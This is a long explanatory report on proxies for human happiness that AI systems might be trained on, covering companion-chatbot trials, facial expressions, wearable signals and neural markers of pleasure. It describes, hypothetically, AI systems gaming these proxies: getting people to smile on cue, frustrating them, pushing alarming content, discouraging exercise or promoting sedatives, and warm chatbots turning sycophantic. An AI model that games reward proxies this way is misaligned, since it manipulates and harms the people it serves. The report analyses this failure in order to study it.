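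Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that rising attachment and fading excitement can also be healthy, since both happen in good marriages. But they point out that people felt less understood by the chatbot as the month went on, and that this decline was faster with relationship-seeking versions. Together with the lack of any benefit to emotional health, this makes it less likely that the pattern was healthy.

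The trial therefore gives good evidence that first impressions overstate how much people will enjoy a warm chatbot later. Its evidence that wanting grows while liking fades is suggestive, and a stronger test would let people choose how often to use the chatbot. The model was also much smaller than the leading systems of the time. Steering it toward warmth made it more sycophantic, so some of the effects may come from flattery.

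### What OpenAI says it optimizes

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 4, 2025), OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for. It added, "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked." OpenAI also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions and said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, beyond whether users liked an answer in the moment.

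In the same statement, the company says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it takes returning as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The model of Kleinberg and colleagues offers some support for this. In the model, the reflective system decides whether to visit, so a visit is better evidence of welfare than a long session. Return visits lose this advantage if cues or attachment also bring people back. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who had used relationship-seeking chatbots were more interested in future AI companionship, although those chatbots were no more helpful and did not improve their emotional health. If that interest led to more visits, a company that judged usefulness by return visits would count the relationship-seeking chatbots as more useful.

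Return visits also matter to OpenAI commercially. In a statement about its business, OpenAI reports that its daily and weekly active users continue to reach record highs, and names its products and its ways of earning money among the causes. This doesn't show that OpenAI trains its models to bring people back, since a company can monitor a number without optimizing it. But if staff favor versions with better retention when they choose which to release, they are selecting for return visits even if no reward model ever scores those visits.

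Whether people did what they came for is a better target in principle, because it refers to a goal they had before the conversation. But it is harder to observe, because someone who closes the app after two minutes may have found the answer or given up. The company has to infer which from the conversation or ask them, and asking brings back the problems of self-report. The test works best for tasks with a clear end, such as understanding a lab result. A person who opens a chatbot because they are lonely may get the conversation they came for every evening and be no less lonely after a month.

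## Facial expression

Clicks and viewing time mainly track wanting, so a developer who cares about liking might look at people's facial expressions instead, as Berridge's laboratory did with rats. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, proposed something similar for machines far more intelligent than people. In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), he rejected laws like Isaac Asimov's for fictional robots, because laws are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine would look for loopholes. He wanted to give machines a built-in concern for people instead. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result into more complex machines as their source of reward.

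Hibbard also warned against reducing this concern to a single number, because a machine that maximized average happiness might raise the average by causing the deaths of unhappy people. His model was a mother's love for her children, because she values each child and puts her energy where it is needed.

### The smiling-faces objection

In 2006, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, criticized the proposal in a draft book chapter. He wondered whether a network trained to recognize smiles would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category as a smiling person. If it did, he asked, and a superintelligent machine took its reward from that network, "would the galaxy end up tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces?"

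In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answered that even simple networks can learn to tell smiley faces from human ones. He also argued that the scenario is contradictory because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a drawing from a face.

In their online exchange, Yudkowsky replied that the recognizer defines what the machine pursues, and nothing makes the machine revise that definition to match what its programmers meant. This largely answers the charge of contradiction. A machine that can distinguish molecular smiley faces from people could still make billions of the faces, because its reward depends on the recognizer's output and not on its own understanding. Hibbard is right that developers could train the recognizer to reject smiley faces, but they would have to think of every such case in advance. The machine cannot produce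 the strangest cases while it is weak, so developers cannot correct them during training.

This is an extremal Goodhart effect. How a real system would generalize from human smiles is uncertain. Much less powerful systems could fail in more ordinary ways, because people smile for many reasons besides happiness.

### How researchers and software read a face

Most researchers describe faces with the Facial Action Coding System, which divides visible movement into *action units*, each corresponding to a muscle or a small group of muscles. Action unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips, and action unit 6 raises the cheeks and wrinkles the skin beside the eyes. Together they make a Duchenne smile, which many psychologists regarded as the sign of genuine happiness. The codes record only movement, so concluding that someone is happy requires a further inference.

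A trained person needs 30 to 45 minutes to code a five-second clip, according to *More than just smiling* (Manokara, Teulings and colleagues, 2026), so researchers have been trying to automate the work for decades. In the same year as Hibbard's article, KurzweilAI's *Program detects emotions in facial expressions* (2001) described a program from the University of California, San Diego, that used 46 action units. Its developers were integrating it into AIBO, Sony's robot dog, so that the dog could respond to people's emotions.

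Manokara and colleagues compared a commercial program, FaceReader, with a certified human coder on 264 clips. The two agreed acceptably on only 10 of the 25 action units the program scores, but those 10 included both parts of the Duchenne smile. Because the study used only one human coder, some of the disagreements may have been the coder's mistakes.

Other classifiers learn emotion labels directly. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) used a neural network trained on about 340,000 human ratings of YouTube clips to predict how raters would label a face. *Faking It Isn’t Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) argues that researchers often confuse agreement among observers with accuracy about what the person feels. A system that maximized the classifier's "joy" score would learn to make people look joyful to raters, whether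 or not they felt joy.

*Facial electromyography* is more sensitive because it detects muscle contractions too small to see. Electrodes on the face record the electrical activity of a few muscles, usually the zygomaticus major, which produces smiles, and the corrugator supercilii, which produces frowns. The method suits laboratories better than consumer products, since few people would wear electrodes on their faces all day.

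### A drug experiment on smiling and frowning

In *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption*, Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues (2020) used electromyography to run an experiment on people similar to the rat experiments. Of their 131 healthy volunteers, 42 took amisulpride, which blocks dopamine receptors, 44 took the opioid blocker naltrexone, and 45 took a placebo. The rewards were sweet milk with varying amounts of chocolate flavor and gentle strokes on the forearm.

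In each trial, the volunteers saw on a screen which reward they could win and rated how much they wanted it. They then squeezed a handle, and squeezing harder gave them a better chance of getting it. After receiving a reward, they rated how much they liked it. If people respond as rats do, both drugs should reduce wanting, but only naltrexone should reduce liking.

The results for wanting partly fit this prediction. Average effort for food was 80 in the placebo group, 75 with amisulpride and 74 with naltrexone, on a scale that ended at each person's strongest squeeze. The drugs had no clear effect on effort for touch. Both drugs increased frowning-muscle activity while people anticipated food, which Korb and colleagues interpret as a sign of less anticipated pleasure. Neither drug changed ratings of wanting or liking, so the differences in effort and facial activity did not appear in people's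 own reports.

The results for liking are weaker. In the placebo group, the more people liked a reward, the more active their smiling muscles were when they received it. This relationship reversed in the naltrexone group and was almost flat in the amisulpride group. The difference among the groups had a p-value of 0.09 after correction for multiple tests, above the usual threshold of 0.05, but a separate Bayesian analysis supported the effect of naltrexone. The amisulpride group did not differ reliably from either other group. The experiment therefore cannot show that blocking dopamine leaves smiles of pleasure intact, which is the part of the rat findings that matters most here. Korb and colleagues also note that their dose of amisulpride was relatively low.

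eLife's *Pleasure’s neurochemistry*, a summary for general readers from the journal that published the experiment, describes people on naltrexone as smiling less when they received a reward. This is too simple, because their smiling-muscle activity did not fall overall. What changed was its relationship to how much they liked the reward. In *Opioid-blunted cortisol response to stress is associated with increased negative mood*, a trial that used morphine and pleasant touch, the drug had no significant effect on either muscle.

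Korb and colleagues also found that the more people wanted the food, the more active their smiling muscle was before it arrived. A smile can therefore accompany wanting as well as liking. A video app that counts every smile will add smiles of anticipation during a trailer to smiles of enjoyment during the film.

### How closely smiles follow happiness

In 2019, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and her colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 published findings on faces and emotions. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, they found that people scowl only about 25 percent of the time when they are angry, and also scowl when they are concentrating. They concluded that the same expression can mean different things depending on the person, the situation and the culture.

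In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) combined studies of six emotions, including happiness. Among studies that scored complete expressions by action unit, they found an average co-occurrence of 0.13, where 1 would mean the predicted expression always accompanied the emotion. In an earlier version of the analysis, the strength of an expression correlated with the strength of the emotion at 0.32 on average.

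*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) interprets the same data differently, noting that the association is as much as 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. Both interpretations can be right because they use different standards. A correlation of 0.32 is substantial for psychology, but expression still accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in feeling. That may be enough to show that faces and feelings are connected, but it is a poor basis for judging how one person feels.

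Some studies find a closer link between feeling and expression. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions*, a study of competitive tennis, reports a correlation of 0.58 between how positive players felt after winning a point and how positive their expressions were. The correlation was measured within each player, so it isn't distorted by some people being more expressive than others. Happiness may also be easier to see than most emotions. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, it was one of only three emotions out of 13 that actors posed with moderate reliability.

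Cowen and colleagues present the largest body of evidence for a link between facial expressions and feelings. They collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people watching 2,185 short videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, and asked the viewers what they felt. When they averaged many viewers' expressions, they could predict the average feeling a video produced, with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. With one viewer's recording per video, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.14.

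The benefit of averaging follows from a simple formula. If one recording captures a share s of the variation in average expression, then N recordings capture:

Share = N × s / (1 − s + N × s)

For American viewers s was 0.145, so 10 recordings capture about 63 percent and 50 capture about 89 percent. For Japanese viewers s was only 0.031, so 50 recordings capture about 62 percent. A streaming company could therefore learn from faces which videos amuse its audience, but much less about any particular viewer.

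The researchers told viewers to use their faces expressively, which probably strengthened the link between expression and reported feeling. But they compared each person's expression with other people's reported feelings, so the low figures for single recordings partly reflect real differences in how people felt. The study included only 61 Japanese participants, and its lead author works at Hume AI, which develops AI for interpreting emotional expression.

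Cowen and colleagues also found that people in Japan expressed many emotions, including joy, much less intensely than people in North America and Europe, although the expressions reflected similar feelings. A system that compared raw smile intensity would wrongly rate its Japanese users as less happy. Adjusting for each country's usual intensity removed most of the problem.

### What a system rewarded for smiles would learn

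Learning from faces can work on a small scale. In 2018, Natasha Jaques and colleagues recorded a small group of people's facial reactions to sketches by a drawing program, then trained the program to make sketches that it predicted would produce more positive expressions. New viewers smiled more at the results and rated them more highly. But the program could only draw, so it had few ways to make people smile without pleasing them, whereas a general assistant would have many more.

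Manokara and colleagues asked 163 Dutch speakers to describe, alone in front of a camera, times when they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. Smiling was a distinctive feature of eight of the emotions, including amusement, sensory pleasure and triumph, and people smiled in 89 percent of the clips about amusement. Smiling was not distinctive of gratitude, hope, pride, relief or interest, and admiration and being moved had no distinctive facial movements. The differences between emotions were small, and people remembering an event may look different from people living through it. Still, an assistant rewarded for smiles would have an incentive to favor jokes and funny videos over a conversation that left someone hopeful about their future.

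A system might also learn to increase smiles by putting people in company. Crivelli, Carrera and Fernández-Dols found that only 8 of 55 judo fighters in one study and 25 of 119 in another produced a Duchenne smile just after winning a match. Interacting with an audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' own reports of how happy they were. An assistant that arranged a video call would therefore probably record more smiles than one that left its user to enjoy a novel, even if the user preferred the novel.

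People also smile falsely out of politeness. Dawel and colleagues explain that the face has two control systems, one for spontaneous expressions and one for deliberate ones. Some patients with brain damage can smile on request but not at a pleasant event, while others have the reverse problem. In most people the two systems work together, so someone who is angry at their boss can hide it with a smile. Politeness could likewise lead people to smile at a friendly robot that has just given them bad advice.

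People sometimes smile when they are displeased. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* cites an experiment by Hoque and colleagues in which people smiled during both a frustrating task and a delightful one. An assistant that mistook the frustrated smiles for pleasure could learn to frustrate people.

The simplest way for an AI to raise a smile-based measure is to ask people to smile or reward them for it. Counting only Duchenne smiles would not prevent this, because people can make those deliberately too. Averaging across users removes differences between individuals, but the average still rises if the system teaches everyone to smile at the camera.

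### The European ban on inferring emotions

Since February 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers both selling and using such systems for this purpose. The Act's preamble cites serious concerns about the science behind these systems, noting that expressions vary between cultures and situations and even within one person. It also mentions the imbalance of power at work and in education, where an employee or student may be unable to refuse.

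The preamble distinguishes detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile, from using it to infer an emotion. Software that waits for everyone to smile before taking a group photo does not infer emotions, but an AI system that treats smiles as a measure of happiness almost certainly does, because it uses the smile only as a sign of how someone feels. A European school therefore could not use a tutoring program that adjusted its lessons to make pupils look happier.

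Outside work and education, the Act generally classifies emotion recognition as high-risk instead of banning it. The ban does not cover an adult using the same tutoring program at home, although smiles are no more reliable there as a sign of how the person feels.

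## Physiological and wearable signals

Bodily signals such as palm sweat are attractive as a measure of happiness partly because, according to *FEEL* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), they are less open to conscious control and social masking than facial expressions. Universiteit Leiden (2025) estimates that about 455 million people used a smartwatch in 2024, and an AI system connected to those watches could get a new reading every few minutes without asking the wearers anything.

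Most physiological and wearable signals reflect *arousal* (how activated the body and mind are). They contain much less information about *valence* (how pleasant or unpleasant a person's state is).

### How the signals arise

Most of the signals come from the autonomic nervous system, the nerves that run the heart, sweat glands and other organs without deliberate control. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for action, and its parasympathetic branch slows the body down for rest.

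| Signal | How it arises | What changes it besides emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | Sympathetic nerves speed the heart up and parasympathetic nerves slow it down | Exercise, standing up, fever |
| Heart-rate variability (differences in the time between beats) | Mostly from parasympathetic nerves, whose effect rises and falls with each breath | Breathing rate, age, exercise |
| Skin conductance | Sympathetic nerves make the sweat glands release sweat, which conducts electricity | Heat, exercise, caffeine |
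| Skin temperature | Sympathetic nerves narrow blood vessels in the skin, which cools it | Weather, clothing |
| Movement | A motion sensor records what the muscles do | Housework, commuting |
| Sleep | The device estimates it from stillness and heart rate | Lying awake without moving |

*Towards PPG-based anger detection for emotion regulation* explains that in anger, sympathetic activity rises and parasympathetic activity falls, so the heart beats faster and more evenly. Running for a bus has the same effect. Wearables mostly distinguish feelings by arousal, not by valence.

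| | Unpleasant | Pleasant | What a wearable tends to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| High arousal | Fear before a speech, anger in traffic | Joy at a wedding, delight at a winning goal | Faster heart, lower variability, more sweat |
| Low arousal | Boredom, gloom | Contentment, a lazy Sunday | Slower heart, higher variability, less sweat |

Exercise produces the signals in the top row whatever the person's mood, and coffee can produce some of them.

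### The search for a bodily signature of happiness

Some psychologists have argued that each emotion has its own autonomic pattern, which a good enough sensor could recognize. In 2010, Sylvia Kreibig reviewed 134 studies and found strong evidence for such patterns. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) objects that she relied on the most common direction of change across studies without giving larger studies more weight.

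One meta-analysis combined 202 laboratory studies that compared bodily measurements taken at rest and during an emotion. It included 739 effect sizes for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and a neutral state. Of these, 99 were for happiness, from 26 studies with 2,899 participants. On average, about 59 percent of the bodily measures increased across the emotions, but the pattern of increases did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Results for the same emotion also varied considerably between studies, and the method used to produce the emotion explained little of this variation.

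In one study of 60 people, anger and happiness raised heart rate by the same amount (0.18 on a scale where 0 means no change from rest). The change during happiness was −0.31 in a study of nine people and 0.97 in a study of ten.

Siegel and colleagues tested emotion categories and left valence for a separate report, so bodily signals may still contain information about pleasantness. But happiness was the only pleasant emotion of the five, so a strong valence signal should have made it stand out.

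*Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* gives some support to the view that bodily signals vary with emotion. When healthy older adults watched emotional videos, certain brief combinations of bodily signals occurred more often during some videos than others. Everyone watched the videos in the same order, so tiredness or the order itself might explain part of the result.

Siegel and colleagues favor the explanation that the autonomic system supports whatever a person is doing or about to do. Shouting in anger and freezing in anger make different demands on the heart. Likewise, someone dancing happily and someone reading happily will produce very different physiological signals.

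### Stress scores and felt stress

Many watches convert these signals into a score with an emotional name. Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, tested three such scores on 781 students in the Netherlands, who wore a Garmin watch for about three months. Four times a day, the students rated statements such as "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. The researchers compared each answer with the watch's average reading in the surrounding half hour. Garmin calculates its 0-to-100 stress score from heart rate, heart-rate variability and activity, but does not publish the full method.

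| What students reported | What the watch recorded | Link within the same person, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling stressed | Stress score | 0.026 |
| Feeling tired | "Body battery" score | −0.082 |
| Having slept well | Hours of sleep | 0.26 |

The tiredness figure is negative because a higher "body battery" should mean less tiredness. The stress result stayed close to zero when the researchers changed the length and timing of the half-hour window. The link between stress scores and felt stress also varied between students. If that variation follows the bell curve the researchers' model assumes, about 35 percent of students had *lower* stress scores when they felt more stressed.

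The watch's stress score is a poor target even if felt stress fully caused its small average link with reported stress. The score was on average 0.49 points higher for each extra point of reported stress, so reducing a student's stress from the worst rating to the best would lower the score by about 3 points. Scores were about 19 points lower in the morning than at midday. A system rewarded for low scores would therefore gain far more by keeping students in bed than by solving the problems that cause their stress.

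Siepe and colleagues suggest that excitement may raise the stress score just as distress does. According to Android Authority, Eiko Fried, one of the researchers, said that his own Garmin had shown him as stressed at the gym and while he was catching up with an old friend at a wedding. But arousal may not fully explain the mismatch between the watch's score and reported stress. The students mostly reported low stress, which left little variation to detect, and a single question may miss much of what people mean by stress. More than half of the watch's stress readings were 25 or below, the range Garmin labels as rest. *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements* (2025) found that heart rate had the strongest link with reported stress, while Garmin's score added little. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from the formula rather than the signals.

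Sleep was the most successful measure. One extra point of reported sleep quality was associated with about 20 more minutes of recorded sleep. But people can sleep well without being happy, and a system rewarded for hours of sleep could persuade people to stay in bed longer.

### Which signals contain information about valence

According to *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, heart rate, facial muscle activity and the startle reflex are more specific to valence, while skin conductance and pupil size are more specific to arousal. Heart rate is most useful as a measure of valence when people sit still in a laboratory, because walking can change it far more than looking at a picture does.

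The startle reflex is the blink that follows a sudden noise. People blink harder when they are looking at something unpleasant and less hard when they are looking at something pleasant. Skin conductance rises for both thrilling and horrifying pictures. The reflex would be impractical for a consumer device to measure because the device would have to startle the user repeatedly.

Even these laboratory results mostly describe averages. Koppold, Lonsdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Intraindividual Variability Matters*, reanalyzed data from samples of 695 and 64 people. In their main analysis, they tested whether emotional pictures with similar ratings produced similar skin conductance and startle responses in volunteers. When they averaged the responses across people first, the correlation was 0.55 between skin conductance and arousal, and 0.69 between startle and valence. When they analyzed each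 person separately, the average correlations were 0.014 and 0.004.

Part of this drop probably reflects noise, since a single skin response is an unreliable measurement. But Koppold and colleagues also found that pictures a person rated as calm produced similar, mostly small sweat responses, while those the person rated as highly arousing produced responses that differed considerably from one another. The smaller sample replicated this pattern for skin conductance but only partly replicated the results for startle and valence. As with facial expressions, the average across an audience is therefore much more informative than one viewer's response.

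### Predicting valence in new people

Machine learning can combine several weak signals, and a fair test must use people whose data did not help to train the model. Singh and colleagues ran such tests on 19 public data sets with 16 types of model, using only skin conductance and pulse. They divided moments into pleasant and unpleasant and scored each model with the F1 measure:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

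For a model that detects pleasant moments, precision is the share of the moments it labels pleasant that were pleasant, and recall is the share of all pleasant moments that it detects. A perfect model scores 1 on both.

Across data sets, the best valence score ranged from 0.40, for people speaking in public, to 0.98, for a laboratory study of stress and amusement. In four data sets from daily life or work, the best scores were 0.41, 0.47, 0.62 and 0.94. The best model did better on valence in nine data sets and on arousal in nine, with one tie, so valence was not consistently harder to predict.

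This counts against the strongest version of the claim that wearables detect only arousal, but the high scores are less impressive for two reasons. In the data set with the score of 0.98, the main unpleasant experience was a stressful speaking and arithmetic test, while the other experiences included reading, meditation and funny videos, so a model could have identified the unpleasant one from arousal alone. F1 can also be high when one answer is much more common than the other. If 90 percent of someone's moments are pleasant, a model that always answers "pleasant" has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 1, so its F1 for the pleasant class is 0.95.

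Hagos, Aryal and Burge (2026), in *From Stress to Affect*, reported better results on EmoWear, a data set of 48 people who watched emotional videos. They tested their model on each person after training it on the other 47. It classified valence correctly 90.0 percent of the time and arousal 91.8 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Singh and colleagues' best F1 for valence on the same data set was 0.78. Hagos and colleagues used seven signals, including breathing and movement from a chest strap, which may explain some of the difference. The same videos were also used in training and testing, so the model may have partly learned typical reactions to particular clips.

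Other recent results are lower. Using heart and skin-conductance signals, *Emotion Recognition from Physiological Signals Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (2026) reached at most 53.4 percent, for arousal. In *Why Nonlinear Models Matter* (2025), accuracy on new people averaged 71 percent for data on stress and exercise and 50 percent for mental effort, with large differences between individuals. Knowing a person's usual readings helps, so Singh and colleagues adjusted each person's features to that person's own range.

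### What a system rewarded for these signals would learn

Suppose a streaming service gives its viewers wristbands and trains its recommendations to raise skin conductance. Comedies and live concerts would score well, but so would horror films, cliffhangers and alarming news. According to *Reliability of Physiological Responses Induced by Basic Emotions*, negative emotions produce stronger autonomic responses than positive ones. A system that searched for the strongest response would therefore tend to end up recommending alarming programs, even if most of the exciting programs in its training data were enjoyable. This would be an extremal Goodhart effect.

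Wanting makes the problem worse. If the autonomic system prepares the body for expected actions, as Siegel and colleagues propose, then anticipating a reward can raise arousal before there is anything to like. A countdown to a prize draw can keep people excited for ten minutes, even though only one of them enjoys winning. Return visits would again be a poor check on enjoyment, because cliffhangers increase them too.

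Rewarding calm signals leads to a different failure. A wellness app that tried to lower heart rate could succeed by recommending a quiet evening, or equally well by discouraging exercise, parties and difficult conversations. Sedatives would also help it meet that target, and beta blockers, a common type of heart medicine, slow the heart directly, whether or not they make anyone happier. A bored or lonely person on a sofa could have the same readings as a contented one. Aiming for moderate arousal would avoid both extremes but would still not distinguish pleasant from unpleasant states.

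Bodily signals have worked better as a warning of danger. In an early experiment, McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, built a reward for a simulated driving system from measurements of people's pulses, which change when a driver gets too close to an edge or takes a bend too fast. The system learned faster and had fewer collisions while learning. Arousal was informative here because a sudden surge while driving usually means danger, so its valence could be inferred from the setting. The system also could not change anyone's pulse, whereas a recommender affects the people whose signals it measures.

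Context can help a wearable in the same way. A motion sensor can rule out exercise, and a calendar can show that the owner is at a wedding rather than a job interview. But the calendar then provides most of the information about valence, and a system rewarded for "excitement at parties" would learn to send people to parties, including those who dread them. It is safer to use the signals to decide when to ask people how they feel, for example when their heart rate jumps while they are sitting still. Their answers would supply the valence, with the usual weaknesses of self-report.

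## Neural markers of pleasure

Pulse and sweat are only indirect signs of pleasure, so a developer might prefer to measure brain activity. A neural marker is a measurement of brain activity that stands in for a mental state. Before using one as a target, the developer would need to know whether the activity *encodes* pleasure, meaning that it rises and falls with how pleasant an experience is, or *causes* pleasure, meaning that changing the activity changes the pleasure. Raising activity that encodes pleasure without causing it would not make an experience more pleasant, just as holding a match under a thermometer raises the reading without warming the room.

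### Encoding and causing

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the usual way to scan a working brain, measures changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of many thousands of nerve cells at once. It can show that activity in a brain region tracks pleasure, but not that the region causes it. Berridge and Kringelbach point out that a region may become active during a pleasant meal because it supports memory, attention or decisions about the meal, without producing any of the pleasure.

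The strictest test of whether a brain region encodes pleasure keeps the stimulus the same and changes how pleasant it is, for example by having people eat one food until they tire of it. A region that encodes pleasure should then respond less to the food, while one that encodes sweetness should respond as before. An area toward the front of the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes, passes this test. A neighboring area closer to the midline does not, although its activity also correlates with pleasure ratings.

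To find out what causes pleasure, researchers have to interfere with the brain or study people with brain damage. In the 1950s, surgeons removed or disconnected most of the prefrontal lobe in thousands of lobotomy patients, who kept most of their capacity for pleasure as far as anyone could tell. One patient who had lost the orbitofrontal cortex and much other brain tissue described "a strong feeling of happiness" when playing games with researchers. Some children born with almost no cortex smile and giggle when a familiar adult plays with them, although researchers cannot tell from this what the children feel. People can therefore apparently enjoy things without the front of the orbitofrontal cortex, although its activity may still be a good measure of pleasure.

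### Opioid hotspots

The best causal evidence comes from rats. In a few small areas, which Berridge's laboratory calls hedonic hotspots, injecting a drug that mimics the brain's own opioids makes rats show more liking reactions to sugar. The hotspot in the nucleus accumbens is about one cubic millimeter, a tenth of the whole structure, and an injection there at least doubles the reactions. *The Ventral Pallidum and Hedonic Reward* (Smith and Berridge, 2005) maps a second hotspot in the ventral pallidum, which receives much of the accumbens's output. There may be others in the cortex and brainstem.

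The location of the injection matters as much as the drug. Berridge and Kringelbach review what happens when researchers vary both within the accumbens:

| Injection | Liking reactions to sugar | Wanting to eat |
|---|---|---|
| Opioid drug in the hotspot | At least double | Rises |
| Dopamine-stimulating drug in the hotspot | No change | Rises |
| Opioid drug in a "coldspot" farther back | Fall by about half | Rises |

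All three injections raise wanting by similar amounts, so a marker of wanting would not distinguish a rat that enjoys its sugar twice as much from one that enjoys it half as much.

The two main hotspots also depend on each other. Blocking opioid receptors in either one prevents an injection in the other from raising liking. Berridge suggests that intense pleasures may be rarer than intense desires partly because this system is more fragile than the large, robust system for wanting.

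The hotspot in the ventral pallidum is unusual because normal liking seems to require it. Rats with damage there gape and shake their heads at sugar as if it were bitter, whereas rats with a damaged nucleus accumbens still show normal liking. The ventral pallidum is therefore the obvious candidate if any single structure can provide a marker of pleasure.

### Mixed signals in the ventral pallidum

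In *Disentangling pleasure from incentive salience and learning signals in brain reward circuitry*, Smith, Berridge and Aldridge (2011) recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum of rats to see whether their firing tracked prediction, wanting or liking. The rats learned a fixed sequence of two cues followed by sugar. The first cue gave the most predictive information, since the rest of the sequence followed from it. The second cue triggered the most wanting because it was closest to the reward, and the sugar produced liking.

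The researchers then injected drugs into the accumbens. An opioid drug increased firing in response to both the sugar and the second cue. A dopamine-stimulating drug increased only the response to the second cue. Neither drug changed the response to the first cue, so this small structure carried separate signals for liking, wanting and learning. Different groups of cells carried the liking and wanting signals, and the wanting signal involved faster firing.

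Smith and colleagues could separate the signals because they recorded individual cells and knew which event was happening at each moment. A device that added up all the activity in the ventral pallidum would have recorded a rise after either drug, although only one increased liking.

Hegedüs, Heckenast and Hangya (2021), in *Differential recruitment of ventral pallidal e-types by behaviorally salient stimuli*, found that 54 percent of cells in the ventral pallidum of mice responded to punishment, 48 percent to reward and 32 percent to sounds that predicted one or the other. A rise in total activity there could therefore mean that something bad had happened.

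Recording from one type of cell may not give a reliable marker of pleasure either. In the preprint *Ventral Pallidum Cholinergic Neurons Respond to Reward and Signal Reward Value*, Gannon, Setara and colleagues (2026) studied cells that make up about a tenth of the mouse ventral pallidum. These cells responded less when the researchers diluted the reward, as a pleasure signal should. But they responded more when the mice had already eaten some of the reward, although animals usually like a food less as they fill up.

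### A pattern of pleasure in brain scans

The human ventral pallidum is about 6 millimeters long, and an fMRI scan blurs neighboring cells together. In *A mesocorticolimbic signature of pleasure in the human brain* (2023), Kragel, Treadway and colleagues therefore looked for a pattern of activity across many regions. They combined scans of 494 people from 28 studies. In ten studies, researchers tried to produce pleasure with music, money, social scenes, or pictures of food or nudity. The other 18 involved pain, negative emotion or demanding mental tasks.

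A statistical method gave each small block of brain tissue a weight, positive if activity there pointed to pleasure and negative if it pointed away. The score of a new scan is

Score = (w · x) / (|w| × |x|)

Here w is the vector of weights, x is the vector of activity levels, and w · x is the sum of each weight times the matching activity level. Dividing by the vectors' lengths, |w| and |x|, gives a number between −1 and 1 that depends on the shape of the activity pattern but not on its strength.

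Kragel and colleagues tested the signature on four studies they had not used to build it. The last column of the table shows how often a randomly chosen scan from the first condition would score higher than a randomly chosen scan from the second. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Comparison | People | Chance of a higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant drink and neutral drink | 13 | 0.80 |
| Choosing funny captions and choosing descriptive ones | 24 | 0.82 |
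| Cue for a $5 reward and cue for a $1 reward | 26 | 0.68 |
| Winning money and losing money | 26 | 0.68 |

The signature responded more to pleasure than to money across the four studies, which supports the idea that it tracks liking more than wanting or learning. Another signature, which other researchers had trained on monetary rewards, separated wins from losses well, at 0.85, but could not identify states of pleasure. But the samples were small, and the result for drinks narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058).

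Kragel and colleagues ran two further tests that matter for using the signature as a target. When they replaced the detailed weights with one average per region, the signature no longer responded more to pleasure than to money. A region's total activity is therefore a poor marker of pleasure even when its fine pattern is a good one. They also removed all signals from regions known to contain hotspots in rats. The signature still detected pleasant drinks about as well as before, and it detected humor slightly better. It can evidently encode pleasure without input from the tissue most likely to cause it.

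The researchers also compared their weights with maps of where the brain expresses the genes for different receptors. Areas with higher weights tended to express more of the gene for the mu-opioid receptor, the main target of morphine. The simple correlation was statistically reliable but tiny, at 0.066, which accounts for less than half of one percent of the variation. It was stronger than the average for the other receptor genes but not reliably stronger than the correlation for one of the dopamine receptor genes, so it is weak evidence that the signature isolates liking.

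The training data also leave it unclear whether the signature tracks liking or wanting. Eight of the ten pleasure studies showed people images, and a picture of a cake is closer to a cue for eating than to the taste of cake. The other evidence against the signature tracking wanting is its performance on real drinks and on cartoons.

### Blocking and tracing opioids in people

Researchers can also test the role of opioids in human pleasure by blocking their receptors. Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018), in *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, scanned 19 men on two days, once after the opioid blocker naloxone and once after a placebo. In each trial, a symbol told the men whether the reward was money or an erotic picture, and how good it would be. If they pressed a button quickly enough, they saw the reward for 1.5 seconds and rated their pleasure from 0 to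 100. If they were too slow, they rated their frustration.

Naloxone lowered the pleasure ratings, most clearly for the most explicit pictures. It also weakened the brain's response to those pictures in several regions, including the ventral striatum, which contains the accumbens. The drug had no reliable effect on these regions while the men waited for a picture. Buchel and colleagues conclude that naloxone reduces the pleasure of a reward but not the incentive salience of its cue.

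Buchel and colleagues' own data give some reason for doubt. Naloxone also made the men less frustrated when they missed a picture, which suggests that they had wanted it less. The researchers also tested the waiting period and the delivery of the reward separately, and an effect that is significant in only one may still be of similar size in both. An earlier experiment, in which people simply looked at pictures, found no effect of naloxone on pleasure. Buchel and colleagues suggest that opioids matter more when people have worked for the reward, but that would also be true if naloxone mainly reduced wanting.

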